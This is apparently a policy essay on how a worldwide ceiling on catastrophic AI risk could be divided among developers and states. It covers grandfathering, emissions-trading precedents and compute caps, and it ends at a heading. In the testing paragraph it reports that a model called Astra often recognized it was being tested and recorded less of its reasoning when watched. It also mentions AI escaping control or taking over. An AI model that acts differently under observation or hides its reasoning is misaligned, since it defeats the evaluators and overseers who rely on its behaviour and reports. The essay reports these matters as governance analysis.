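# Dividing a global catastrophic AI risk budget among developers and states

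## What is a catastrophic AI risk budget, and what would it mean to divide one?

A catastrophic AI risk budget is a ceiling on the total probability that AI activity of any kind, by any party, will cause a catastrophe within a given period. No such budget exists. Regulators of older dangerous industries state in advance how much risk to the public they will accept from one reactor or one rocket launch; a risk budget would do the same for a whole technology. If the world adopted one, someone would have to set an allowance for each developer or state, which is the part of the budget it may use.

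A frontier developer is an organisation that trains AI models at or near the highest existing level of capability. Only a few companies currently do this, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The disasters that most worry people in the field are a biological weapon built with a model's help, a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and AI systems that escape human control and do large-scale harm on their own. States are involved because developers work under their laws, and because a catastrophe would also affect people in states that have no frontier developer.

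A risk budget must define the risk it limits before anyone can put a number on it. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, examined the choices involved for a related instrument, the risk threshold, which limits the estimated risk that a given activity may carry. Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity, so a budget stated as a probability needs a fixed severity, such as a number of deaths. It also needs a period, a territory and a rule about which causes count. They note that a twelve-month period suits the business cycle but would miss the harm if a terrorist group needed several years to develop a biological weapon. The territory probably has to be the whole world, since the companies sell everywhere. They suggest that a threshold might count what malicious users do with a model but exclude, for example, harm to workers whom AI systems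 displace.

### A running example

The examples from here on use a fictional world with four developers. Its figures are chosen for easy arithmetic and are not estimates of real risk. One unit of risk is a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe per year, and the budget is 100 units, or 1 in 1,000 per year.

| Developer | Home state | Population of that state | Users | Present risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
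| A | North | 300 million (shared with B) | 500 million | 120 units |
| B | North | 300 million (shared with A) | 400 million | 60 units |
| C | East | 1,400 million | 100 million | 20 units |
| D | South | 2,300 million | none yet | 0 units (plans 40) |

Current risk is 200 units, twice the budget, and D's plans would raise it to 240. A's risk alone exceeds the budget. The two developers in North create 90% of the risk, though North has only 7.5% of the 4 billion people. South has 57.5% of the people and creates none of the risk.

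The 1 in 1,000 budget is an example, not a recommendation. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. The example budget is 1,000 times higher than the highest of those figures, and it covers an event that would presumably be much worse.

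### Why one party's use leaves less for the rest

Suppose that the developers' chances of causing a catastrophe are independent: a disaster at A makes a disaster at B neither more nor less likely. The world gets through the year safely only if every developer does. Write a, b and c for the yearly probabilities at A, B and C. The chance that all three get through is (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c), so the total risk is

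1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c) = a + b + c − (ab + ac + bc) + abc.

In the example, a is 0.0012, b is 0.0006 and c is 0.0002. Their sum is 0.002, or 200 units. The remaining terms are products of small numbers and subtract only about a tenth of a unit, so the exact total is 199.9. Addition is accurate enough for any budget a government might consider, but not for large probabilities. For example, two developers with a one-half chance each have a combined chance of three quarters, while addition would give one.

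The budget does not depend on developers' failures being independent, which is doubtful because two developers might rely on the same flawed safeguard. The probability that at least one of several events occurs can never exceed the sum of their separate probabilities, however the events are connected. If the allowances add up to 100 units and each developer's true risk stays within its allowance, the total risk is therefore at most 100 units. Where failures tend to coincide, the sum overestimates the total risk.

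Attribution is harder when A's model and B's model can each give a terrorist the same usable instructions. Koessler and colleagues mention the ordinary legal test of causation, which is whether the harm would have occurred but for the model. Under this test, neither developer is responsible, because the terrorist could have used the other's model. The harm then counts against nobody's allowance, though it is plainly part of the total. They see a similar danger in letting a company count its competitors' expected systems as part of the background, because each company could then behave recklessly, partly because it expected the others to. A workable budget would need a rule for such cases, either counting the full risk against both developers or splitting it between them. Counting it against both is simpler and safer, but uses up the budget faster.

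Under a rule of this kind, the units are a fixed stock. If B and C continue as they are, they use 80 units and leave 20 for A and D, which together use or want 160. A licensing authority that judges each applicant on its own merits does not face this problem, because approving one applicant does not reduce what is available to the next.

American rocket regulation offers a small precedent for treating separate risks as one sum. Regulators used to apply three limits of 30 in a million each, for explosive debris, toxic release and blast overpressure. They replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million, close to the old sum of 90. An operator with little toxic fuel could then accept a little more risk from debris. But each operator was responsible for all three of its own risks, so the combined limit didn't have to be divided among different parties.

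The budget also renews every year, and the yearly risks accumulate in the same way. If the world used its full 1 in 1,000 every year for fifty years, the chance of a catastrophe over that period would be about 4.9%.

### Who sets limits today

At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set out thresholds at which they would deem a model's severe risks intolerable unless adequately mitigated. The safety frameworks developers have published since then mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which the developer must add safeguards before going further. One example is the ability to give useful instructions for acquiring a biological weapon.

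The main difference between such a threshold and a budget is that the threshold applies to one model at a time. If every developer kept its own risk to exactly 50 units, two developers would produce a total of 100 units and twelve would produce 600, without breaching any framework. The total would depend on the number of developers, which no framework controls.

When only three companies had published policies of this kind, Koessler and colleagues advised companies to define risk thresholds, use them in setting capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. They thought regulators, rather than companies, were ultimately the most legitimate actors to define the acceptable level of risk. Setting that level involves judgements about the value of a life, the claims of future generations and how cautious to be under deep uncertainty. Companies already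 make these judgements implicitly whenever they release a model.

Applied to a worldwide total, that argument supports a broader conclusion than the original one. A regulator in North answers to North's public, but the risk from A and B also falls on East and South. If legitimacy comes from answering to the people exposed, North's regulator cannot provide it alone, and the states without developers have a claim to take part.

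Little of the 2024 advice had appeared in the companies' documents by the end of 2025. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Under their benchmark, a company should state the maximum risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity of harm. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. Their thresholds often rely on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition, and several companies measure their risk relative to that of competitors. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The scores assess written commitments, which may differ from what the companies do in practice but are what an outsider could hold them to.

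So far, the law mostly holds developers to limits they write themselves. California requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of it, though Stelling and colleagues point out that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation. In the European Union, developers can show compliance with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria. Neither arrangement involves adding up the risks from different developers.

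The research literature also offers no settled method that a regulator could adopt. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reviews the risk-management process stage by stage and lists how to determine whether a risk is acceptable as an open question. It also finds that people have so far made comparatively limited use of established risk-management methods on frontier AI. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, reported in August 2026 that the US government and the frontier companies had not agreed on any risk-management guidelines for a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and capabilities rise sharply.

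Even people who want limits tend to describe the goal in words rather than numbers. In his second essay on slowing the frontier, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote of the risks that with the right choices "we can make them very small". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the line in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) and doubts that good operational practice can achieve this. "Very small" could describe an annual risk of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million, and a budget would require choosing between them.

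### Six tests for a rule of division

Any rule for allocating allowances will please some of the four developers and three states more than others, so it helps to choose the criteria for judging rules before looking at particular ones.

Fairness to developers is about how a rule treats companies that want the same thing. Developer A can point to the money it has spent and the products it has built, while developer D can reply that it did nothing wrong by starting late. If a fair rule gives them different allowances, it must do so for a reason that D could accept as valid, even if D disliked the result.

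Fairness to the people exposed to the risk is a separate matter from fairness to developers, because most of those people don't work for a developer. In the example, everyone in the world faces a 1 in 500 chance of catastrophe each year, whether or not they use any of the products. A rule might be perfectly fair to the four companies and still impose that risk on 2.3 billion people in South who had no say in it.

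Developers will also respond to whatever earns them a larger allowance, whether by improving safeguards, growing faster, or reporting misleadingly. A related worry is entrenchment, in which the rule locks in the current order. An incumbent is a developer or state already active at the frontier when the rule takes effect, and a latecomer is one that arrives, or wants to, afterwards. Because an allowance permits research, and research produces the next model, a generous allowance today may widen an incumbent's lead and strengthen its claim to a large allowance later.

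A rule is measurable if an outsider can check the quantity it depends on. Population is easy to check, and users can be counted, with some dispute over duplicate accounts. Present risk is very hard to check, for reasons explained below.

The last test is whether those who must agree to the rule would accept it. North can refuse to sign, and if it does, the rule constrains only 10% of the risk. This test conflicts with several of the others. North would probably most readily accept a rule that lets A and B keep most of what they have, but that rule is also the most likely to keep D out.

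The IFP report contains a comparable list. Its subject is narrower: the automation of AI research and development, and what the US government should do about it now. It proposes that any measure should

- target only those development activities that could lead to serious and irreversible harm;
- slow the spread of existing AI capabilities as little as possible, and ideally speed it up;
- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research and its risks prove unlikely;
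- avoid systematically disadvantaging the more cautious companies and countries;
- avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse, for instance by concentrating power in a small set of companies.

Two of these closely match the tests above. The protection for cautious companies and countries concerns incentives, because penalising caution discourages it. The warning about concentrated power concerns entrenchment, although IFP also has in mind misuse of the regulator itself, which any body handing out allowances would have to guard against. Restricting the measure to serious and irreversible harm affects how the budget is defined more than how it is divided.

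None of the six tests corresponds to IFP's criterion of low cost if the danger proves small, and that criterion counts against the whole scheme. If the true risk from all four developers were 2 units instead of 200, a budget would have held back useful work needlessly, and an elaborate system for dividing it would have added great administrative expense. IFP's list, in turn, omits fairness to the people exposed and whether states without developers would consent. Those omissions are reasonable in advice to one government on preparatory steps, but they would be a serious gap in a rule for dividing a worldwide total.

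### Can anyone measure such small probabilities?

The strongest objection to a risk budget is that nobody can measure the risk it divides. B's 60 units and C's 20 units are yearly chances of 6 in 10,000 and 2 in 10,000, which are too small to distinguish by experience. If a developer's yearly risk is p, the chance of n years without a catastrophe is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. It would therefore take about 5,000 years without a catastrophe to show with 95% confidence, from B's record alone, that its risk is no more than 60 units, and about 15,000 years to show the same for C's 20 units.

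The estimates therefore have to come from modelling and expert judgement, which Koessler and colleagues regard as the main argument against relying on risk thresholds. There is little data from past incidents, and rare, extreme events are difficult to estimate in any field, as are dangers that nobody has thought of. Knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which hold the intelligence on who might misuse them. A company that needs a low estimate can exploit this uncertainty to produce one. One remedy they discuss is to break a risk into steps and give each step to a different assessor. For a biological attack, the steps would be ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. This makes it harder for any one assessor to aim at a desired total, but the total can still be inaccurate. If each of the five estimates is off by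 a factor of two in the same direction, the product is off by a factor of 32, and a true risk of 20 units could be estimated as anything from less than 1 to 640.

Testing that was supposed to narrow the uncertainty ran into problems in 2026. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026), OpenAI's model Astra recognized about half the time that it was being tested, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they could not say whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, claims more generally that nobody currently knows, even in theory, how to argue compellingly that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. If that is right, the difference between an estimate of 20 units and one of 60 mostly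 reflects who made the estimate.

Dividing the budget makes imprecise risk estimates a bigger problem. A rough estimate of the total risk can still guide general caution. But once each unit of the budget is worth money to its holder, every developer has a reason to argue for a lower estimate of its own risk, and the regulator has no independent measurement to settle the dispute.

The usual reply is that something measurable can stand in for risk. Koessler and colleagues treat the computing power used to train a model ("training compute") as a proxy for its capabilities, and its capabilities as a proxy for the risk it poses. Capabilities are more relevant than compute but harder to measure, and risk itself is the most relevant and the hardest to measure. They would use compute only as a first filter to pick out models that deserve scrutiny, not to decide whether a project may go ahead.

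Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give compute a much larger role. Companies would regularly disclose how they use their computing power, independent auditors would verify the disclosures, and a cap would then limit the share used to make AI more capable. The rest would go to uses such as serving customers and safety research. In their illustration, a company that uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research reduces that share to 19%. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay a runaway acceleration of AI progress by a year, but they think the delay alone would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover.

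The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Koessler and colleagues object to judging a particular model's danger by its training compute, while Larsen and Dean want to slow a company's whole research effort, and compute is a fair measure for that purpose. But a compute limit is a poor guide to how much risk remains. Two developers with equal compute would count equally against a compute budget even if one had far better safeguards, and as training methods improve, the same compute produces more capability and perhaps more danger. Capability limits track risk more closely, though they don't account for who can access a model or how well society has prepared.

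A proxy such as compute is still useful for dividing a risk budget. A regulator can share out a fixed amount of compute without knowing exactly how much risk each unit carries, and the parties will argue over compute for much the same reasons as they would over probabilities. The choice of proxy can even settle part of that argument without anyone noticing. If every company may use the same percentage of its compute for capabilities research, a company with ten times the compute can do ten times as much of that research, so a rule that appears to treat companies equally keeps the largest ones ahead. A proxy also cannot show that the total is safe. Someone still has to judge how much compute or capability corresponds to a risk budget of 100 units, and that judgement is subject to all the uncertainty that the proxy was meant to avoid.

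### The nearest practical forms

The policy debate of 2026 has been about "pacing", which means deliberately limiting how fast frontier capabilities advance, and has hardly addressed budgets of probability. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for pacing. The term is used in different ways. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use it to mean moderating when AIs above a specified capability level are developed within a jurisdiction. IFP proposes that the government identify the automated research activities likely to pose severe risks and, past a set threshold, encourage companies to move resources from them into safety, resilience and wider use of existing AI. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that nobody knows what the term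 means in practice, and sorts the proposals into input limits, safety gates and speed limits.

Input limits reduce the resources, chiefly compute, that go into AI development. Larsen and Dean's cap is an example. Leicht thinks these limits are popular because they are easy to measure and agree to. He also thinks they are fairly easy to game. Of his three kinds, input limits convert most directly into allowances, because compute can be split among A, B, C and D as readily as money.

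Safety gates are standards that a developer must meet before it may develop further. They don't limit total risk, because any number of developers may pass and each one adds whatever risk the gate lets through. Westover has two further objections to gates that only block dangerous deployments. Thieves may steal a company's research and misuse it even if the company never releases a dangerous model, and a developer that waits until danger is close before slowing down may find that slowing down takes longer than it expected. A risk budget would at least cover the risk of theft, because it counts all AI activity and not just releases.

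Speed limits cap progress over a given period, which makes them the closest in form to a yearly budget. They also raise the problem of division. Whichever developer moves first may use up a limit that applies to the frontier as a whole, but if the limit applies to each developer separately, total progress can grow with every new entrant, as total risk does under separate thresholds.

Leicht wants all three in sequence, with the details worked out soon. Otherwise, he expects frightened politicians to adopt a blunt measure, such as banning the deployment of new models or shutting down "a lab or two". Shutting down labs would also divide the budget, by giving some developers an allowance of zero with no stated rule for choosing which.

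## Should developers keep shares based on what they already do?

The simplest way to divide a budget is grandfathering, which gives out allowances in proportion to past or present activity, so that everyone keeps the same share of the new total that they had of the old one. Governments have often started this way when they first capped a pollutant. *Carbon Budgets & Large-Scale Allocation*, a web guide that draws lessons for AI from climate policy, gives the example of a company that has deployed 20% of AI compute and so gets 20% of the risk budget. The guide describes grandfathering as simple and politically feasible for carbon, but objects that for AI it rewards incumbents and penalises new entrants.

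### From baseline to allowance

The regulator first chooses a baseline, which is the recorded level of activity from which it calculates each allowance. It then divides each developer's baseline by the sum of all the baselines, and multiplies the resulting fraction by the budget:

allowance = budget × (developer's baseline ÷ sum of all baselines).

With present risk as the baseline, the fictional world of four developers comes out like this.

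| Developer | Baseline | Fraction | Allowance | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 units | 60% | 60 units | 60 units |
| B | 60 units | 30% | 30 units | 30 units |
| C | 20 units | 10% | 10 units | 10 units |
| D | 0 units | 0% | 0 units | its planned 40 units |

Every active developer halves its risk, because the budget is half of the present total. D gets nothing, no matter how safe its plans are. North holds 90 units, East 10 and South none, so North gets about 42 times as much per person as East.

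Most of the argument over such a rule is about how to set the baselines, since the rest is arithmetic. Suppose A and B had each created 40 units of risk a few years earlier, when C had not yet started. If the regulator used that year as the baseline, A and B would get 50 units each and C would have to close. If it counted firm plans as well as present activity, the baselines would add up to 240, D would get 16.7 units and A would fall to 50. None of these baselines is more correct than the others. Each developer will favour the one that gives it the most, and a developer that expects the rule has a reason to raise its activity beforehand.

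What the baseline measures matters as much as which year it uses. If A had spent heavily on safeguards before the rule and cut its own risk from 120 units to 60, the baselines would add up to 140. A would then get 42.9 units instead of 60, and its rivals would get the difference without having made their systems safer. A baseline of past risk therefore penalises the developer that was careful early. A may still have an easier time once the rule applies, since it would need to cut only 17 more units, but it would already have paid for the first 60-unit cut itself.

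### Do past investments justify a larger share?

A would first argue that it invested in good faith. It built data centres, hired researchers and signed contracts when no law limited catastrophic risk. Governments often protect people who relied on old rules. For example, a new building code rarely requires owners to demolish existing houses. A latecomer has made fewer commitments and loses less if shares are not based on existing activity.

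This argument has some merit, but not enough to justify A's claim. A isn't entitled to impose a risk just because no law forbids it, and the people of East and South never agreed to bear A's 120 units. Reliance can also be honoured without a continuing allowance. A government that bans a dangerous product, for example, can compensate the factory's owners without letting them keep selling it. The claim to good faith also weakens with time. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, so those companies can't say they were unaware of the danger when they invested money after that date.

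In the emissions debate, Bovens (*A Lockean Defense of Grandfathering Emission Rights*, 2011) asks whether John Locke's theory of property can support emission targets in line with a country's present or past emissions. On Locke's account, people who work land that nobody owns can come to own it. Mevis (*Harvesting the flow, without dipping into the stock*, 2011) reports a lecture in which Bovens applied this to the atmosphere. He argued that industrialised countries had invested in a carbon-intensive economy, much as a farmer invests labour in a field, and could therefore claim larger emission rights. Bovens kept Locke's condition that the claim is good only as long as nobody is harmed, or in Locke's phrase, as long as there is "enough, and as good" left for others.

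A fails that condition because its 120 units exceed the whole budget and leave nothing for anyone else. At most, the Lockean argument could protect whatever A was using before the units became scarce. If that was 5 units in the early years, A has a claim to 5, and the other 55 units of its share need a different justification. The farming analogy is also weak, because a farmer's labour makes the field more productive, whereas imposing a risk improves nothing. A did create its models, but if creating something useful earns a share, the baseline should be useful output, and a developer that produced the same output at half the risk should receive just as much.

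In *A Luck-Based Moral Defense of Grandfathering*, Meyer and Sanklecha (2017) argue that Bovens's justification of grandfathering fails even for emissions, but they defend the practice by appealing to luck instead. They credit Bovens and Carl Knight with the first sustained philosophical defences of grandfathering.

Knight's defence is more modest and more convincing. It is based on welfare rather than on any claim that past emitters deserve something. People in a high-emitting country have built their homes, transport and jobs around high emissions, so moving to a given low level is harder for them than for people who already live near that level. An extra unit of emissions therefore improves welfare more in the high-emitting country, at least when both countries start from zero. Under this moderate form of grandfathering, past emissions should get some weight alongside basic needs and the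 ability to pay, but only while this improves people's lives.

How well this argument applies to AI depends on which activities create the risk. If A's units come mainly from serving models that 500 million people already rely on, cutting those people off at once would do real harm, which supports giving A extra room. If the units come mainly from research on a more dangerous successor, the case for extra room is weaker because no users rely on that model yet. The argument also fits the contest between A and B better than the one between A and D, because South has no comparable access and might gain more from a first unit than North would from its ninetieth. Any allowance based on the difficulty of adjusting should shrink as people adjust.

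Under the climate proposal known as contraction and convergence, countries start from their present shares and move by stages to equal ones. If the regulator in the example moved the four developers from grandfathered shares to 25 units each at a constant rate over ten years, after five years A would hold 42.5 units, B 27.5, C 17.5 and D 12.5. The final division could also follow some other principle, with grandfathering setting only the pace of the change.

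### Low disruption and the power to refuse

A second argument for grandfathering, which doesn't depend on what A deserves, is that it limits disruption. Every existing developer stays in business with the same rank and half the activity, so investors, staff and customers can plan for the change. But the rule shifts disruption to D, which has to abandon its whole plan, and to the people in South who would have used D's products. The rule seems less disruptive than it is because the losses of those who haven't started are less visible than layoffs at A.

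In practice, the argument for existing shares that usually wins is that an agreement needs the consent of those it binds. A rule that North refuses to sign would achieve little, and letting North keep 90 of the 100 units is an obvious way to bring it in. But North's own people face the same yearly chance of catastrophe as everyone else, and an agreement would halve it, so North gains from a deal even if its share is well below 90 units. Its threat to walk away is real, but carrying it out would mean losing that reduction in risk. The 90 units are therefore better read as North's opening demand than as the least it would accept.

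The usual version of this argument overlooks that South also has to consent. Under pure grandfathering, South receives no units and has none to sell. If it stays outside and hosts D anyway, the total rises to 140 units, which exceeds the budget. The next entrants may reject a rule that incumbents accept, and nobody can predict those entrants' behaviour from a baseline.

### What happened when governments grandfathered emissions

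Three programmes from the 1990s and 2000s show the rule in operation, and they produced quite different results for newcomers.

The United States capped sulphur dioxide from power plants in 1990 to reduce acid rain. The first phase began in 1995 with 110 large, mostly coal-burning plants, and a second phase brought in nearly all the rest from 2000. The eventual cap of 8.95 million tons a year was about half of what the industry had emitted in 1980. Plants received almost all the allowances free. In the first phase, Congress based allowances mainly on past fuel use rather than past pollution. The main formula multiplied a plant's average fuel use in 1985 to 1987 by a standard emission rate of 2.5 pounds of sulphur dioxide per million British thermal units of fuel. Two plants that had burned the same amount of fuel got the same allowance, even if one had polluted twice as much.

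Multiplying each developer's past compute by one standard level of risk would remove much of the reward for past recklessness. A and B would get equal allowances if they had used equal compute, despite A's doubled risk. D would still get no allowance, because its past compute is zero.

American plants that began operating after 1995 had to buy their allowances too, because they got none for free. Yet the programme doesn't seem to have closed the industry to newcomers. Many new plants opened around 2000, and most burned natural gas, which emits almost no sulphur dioxide, so their owners needed very few allowances. The industry's emissions fell by 36% between 1990 and 2004, while generation from coal rose by a quarter. Incumbents had received valuable allowances for free, but they could sell them, and many sold to utilities in other regions that were not their competitors.

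An older American rule had worse effects. The Clean Air Act of 1970 led to strict standards for new plants and largely exempted existing ones. Owners could not sell the exemption, and it lasted only as long as the old equipment kept running, so they had a reason to keep it running. The economists Maloney and Brady found in 1988 that such regulation slowed the replacement of old plants.

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 applied grandfathering to states. It gave industrialised countries targets for 2008 to 2012, most of them relative to their 1990 emissions: 8% below for the European Union, 7% below for the United States, 6% below for Japan, no change for Russia and 8% above for Australia. Countries negotiated these percentages, but the starting point was grandfathered. The 1990 base year favoured Russia, whose industry had collapsed along with the Soviet Union. Russia's emissions in 2008 were still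 roughly a third below the 1990 level, which gave it a huge surplus of emission allowances that didn't come from any effort to cut emissions.

That surplus probably helped to save the treaty. The United States never ratified it, so it could enter into force only if Russia joined. Russia ratified in 2004, after the European Union had also agreed to back its entry into the World Trade Organization. A generous baseline can therefore help persuade a state to join, but the United States, then the largest emitter, refused even though it could have kept emitting at 93% of its 1990 level. One of its main objections was that developing countries had no targets.

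A risk budget could not copy Kyoto's treatment of latecomers. Kyoto left developing countries outside its cap, so it did not lock them into their past shares, and China's emissions more than doubled between 1990 and 2008. If a risk budget exempted D, its 40 units would have to be subtracted from what the others may use.

When the European Union's Emissions Trading System opened in 2005, it covered some 11,000 power stations and factories. Member states had to give away at least 95% of the allowances in the first three years and at least 90% in the next five. Governments relied heavily on companies' own reports of their past and expected emissions, and gave out too many allowances. When the first verified emissions figures appeared in the spring of 2006, the price of an allowance fell within days from around €30 to about half that, and by the end of 2007 it was close to zero.

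Power companies profited from the scheme while allowances still had a price. Suppose a coal station emits 0.9 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour of electricity, and an allowance for one tonne sells for €20. Each megawatt-hour then uses up allowances that the company could have sold for €18. The company treats that as a cost and raises its price, just as it would if it had bought the allowances. Because it got them free, the increase is profit, which economists call a windfall profit. Sijm, Neuhoff and Chen estimated in 2006 that power companies passed 60% to 100% of such costs on to customers, or about €11 to €18 per megawatt-hour in this example. The analysis firm Point Carbon estimated windfall profits of €23 billion to €71 billion for the power sectors of five countries from 2008 to 2012.

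The European record is mixed on whether free allowances also entrenched the companies that got them. Most member states set aside a reserve of free allowances for new plants. This helped entrants, but in some countries a new coal plant got more than a new gas plant. Most also took the allowances away when a plant closed, which again rewarded owners for keeping old plants open. From 2013, eight years after the scheme began, most power companies had to buy their allowances at auction, so incumbents did not keep the privilege permanently.

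In theory, free allowances should do little to entrench incumbents where companies can trade freely. An incumbent that uses an allowance gives up the chance to sell it, so it faces the same cost per tonne as an entrant that has to buy one. Fowlie and Perloff tested this in a Southern California market for nitrogen oxide allowances and could not detect any effect of a plant's free allocation on its later emissions. Their finding covers emissions, not ownership. A company that got its allowances free is still richer than one that paid, which matters when a newcomer has trouble raising money.

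Developer D would be in a much worse position than a new power plant. It could buy allowances only from its direct rivals, A, B and C, and each would know that D might use them to build a model that replaced its own. If a unit sold for $100 million, D would need $4 billion for the 40 units it wants, while A would hold units worth $6 billion that it had received free because it had once created the most risk. There may also be no AI equivalent of natural gas, which let new power plants enter the industry while using hardly any of the sulphur budget. Allowances for frontier research would also be the means of getting ahead in that research, whereas sulphur permits never gave power plants a comparable advantage. The sulphur programme's good record with entrants is therefore weak evidence of how AI entrants would fare.

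### The same rule inside a compute cap

A policy can grandfather developers' existing shares even if nobody proposes grandfathering. The compute cap that Larsen and Dean proposed in November 2026 has this effect, because a uniform percentage gives each company an allowance in proportion to the chips it already owns or rents. Their 15% case shows how this affects companies of different sizes.

Suppose a large developer has 1 million chips and uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research, as in Larsen and Dean's illustration. A small developer has 100,000 chips and few customers to serve, so it uses 90% of its compute for that research.

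| | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Total chips | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Capabilities research now | 640,000 | 90,000 |
| Capabilities research under a 15% cap | 150,000 | 15,000 |
| Reduction | 77% | 83% |

The large developer does about seven times as much capabilities research as the small one before the cap and ten times as much after it. The cap widens the gap because the smaller company had been catching up by concentrating on research.

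The large company also has better uses for the compute it frees. In Larsen and Dean's illustration, the share of compute used to serve customers rises from 19% to 51%, and the shares for safeguard monitoring and for other research that doesn't advance capabilities each rise from 4% to 11%. A company with hundreds of millions of users can sell that extra service, but one with hardly any users may have to rent out its chips, perhaps to the company it hoped to overtake.

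The cap is looser than ordinary grandfathering in one respect, because it has no fixed base year and a company's allowance grows whenever it acquires more chips. To get back to 640,000 chips of capabilities research, the large developer would need about 4.3 million in total. That is a strong constraint in the short run, but a company with enough money can eventually buy the chips it needs. Larsen and Dean's example disclosures also include idle chips in the total, so under a 15% cap, every 100 unused chips in a new data centre would allow their owner to use 15 others for capabilities research.

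A cap of this kind depends on knowing what each chip is doing. Larsen and Dean propose audited disclosures, perhaps every two weeks, based on a log of each company's workloads, which the company would classify using AI and human judgement. Companies determined to cheat could defeat the basic method, but Larsen and Dean think additional measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's compute, the uncertainty about the large developer would be 60,000 chips, four times the small developer's entire allowance. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that auditors must also confirm that no chips are hidden, because a company could do the forbidden work on unmonitored compute.

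The definition of capabilities research also affects how the budget is divided. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss real capabilities research. They exempt narrow safety work and narrow product development, but suggest that regulators could drop either exemption if exempt work proved too hard to distinguish from capabilities research. Dropping the product exemption would probably hurt small companies most if their main business is adapting models for particular customers.

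Smaller companies were already complaining before this plan appeared. NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) reported their objections in September, after the heads of several leading companies had publicly supported a slowdown. David Bellamy, a researcher at the Institute of Foundation Models in the United Arab Emirates, estimated that his institute's model was about six months behind the best and argued that a freeze would give the market to whoever was ahead when it began. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian company Cohere, said that "a blanket, privately coordinated slowdown is not a neutral safety policy". Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US competition law, warned that new companies in a locked market must either sell to an incumbent or go out of business. Four consumers had also sued Anthropic, OpenAI,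 Google and SpaceXAI, alleging an illegal agreement to slow development.

Bellamy and Frosst have an obvious interest in the outcome, and they describe a freeze or a private agreement, which isn't quite the same as an audited cap. The arithmetic above still confirms their main point for any company the cap covers.

The cap might not cover small developers. Larsen and Dean include an appendix on how pacing could apply to frontier companies only, so they don't assume that every firm with a data centre must comply. Exempting small developers would greatly change the result. If the small developer in the example stayed outside the cap and kept 90,000 chips on capabilities research, the large one, at 150,000, would do less than twice as much. But each exempt company adds risk that the cap doesn't limit. A company that grew past the threshold would also have to cut its research by five-sixths on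 the day it qualified as a frontier developer, so few would choose to cross it openly.

A regulator could modify the flat cap by exempting a first block of chips, much as many countries leave a first portion of income untaxed. Suppose every company may use 50,000 chips for capabilities research without restriction, plus 6.5% of any chips beyond that. The large developer then gets 111,750 and the small one 53,250. Together they use the same 165,000 chips as under the flat 15% cap, but the large developer has only about twice as many as the small one. Using a flat percentage is therefore a choice about how to divide the chips, separate from the choice of how far to slow down.

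Incumbents might lose less under such a schedule than the chip counts suggest. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that, for countries, each step up in capability takes multiplicatively more compute, so giving up a large share of compute sets a country back less than one would expect. If a step takes three times the compute, a tenfold advantage is worth about two steps, and a flat cap preserves both steps. Halving the large developer's allowance again would set it back less than two-thirds of a step. This calculation looks stronger than it is because it treats compute as the only thing that matters, but the direction is probably right.

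Some pacing measures don't divide anything in proportion to size. A deployment freeze bars companies from using models above a set capability level for AI research. It stops the leader first, while a company six months behind carries on until it reaches the same level, so the gap between them narrows. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge compute caps to be about as good as freezes or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two. The comparison is close enough that concern for latecomers would tip it towards the freeze.

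A flat percentage works the same way between states as between companies. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage over China in AI compute at about nine to one. If both countries accepted the same 15% cap, American companies would get 90% of the permitted capabilities research and Chinese companies 10%, the same split as between North and East under grandfathering. If the United States adopted the cap alone and Chinese companies went on using 64% of their compute for capabilities, American companies would still use about twice as much compute for capabilities as Chinese companies. Signing would therefore take China from a two-to-one disadvantage to a nine-to-one disadvantage, so it would need some other reason to sign, such as the lower risk or a larger percentage.

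## Would the rule set off a rush to raise baselines before it starts?

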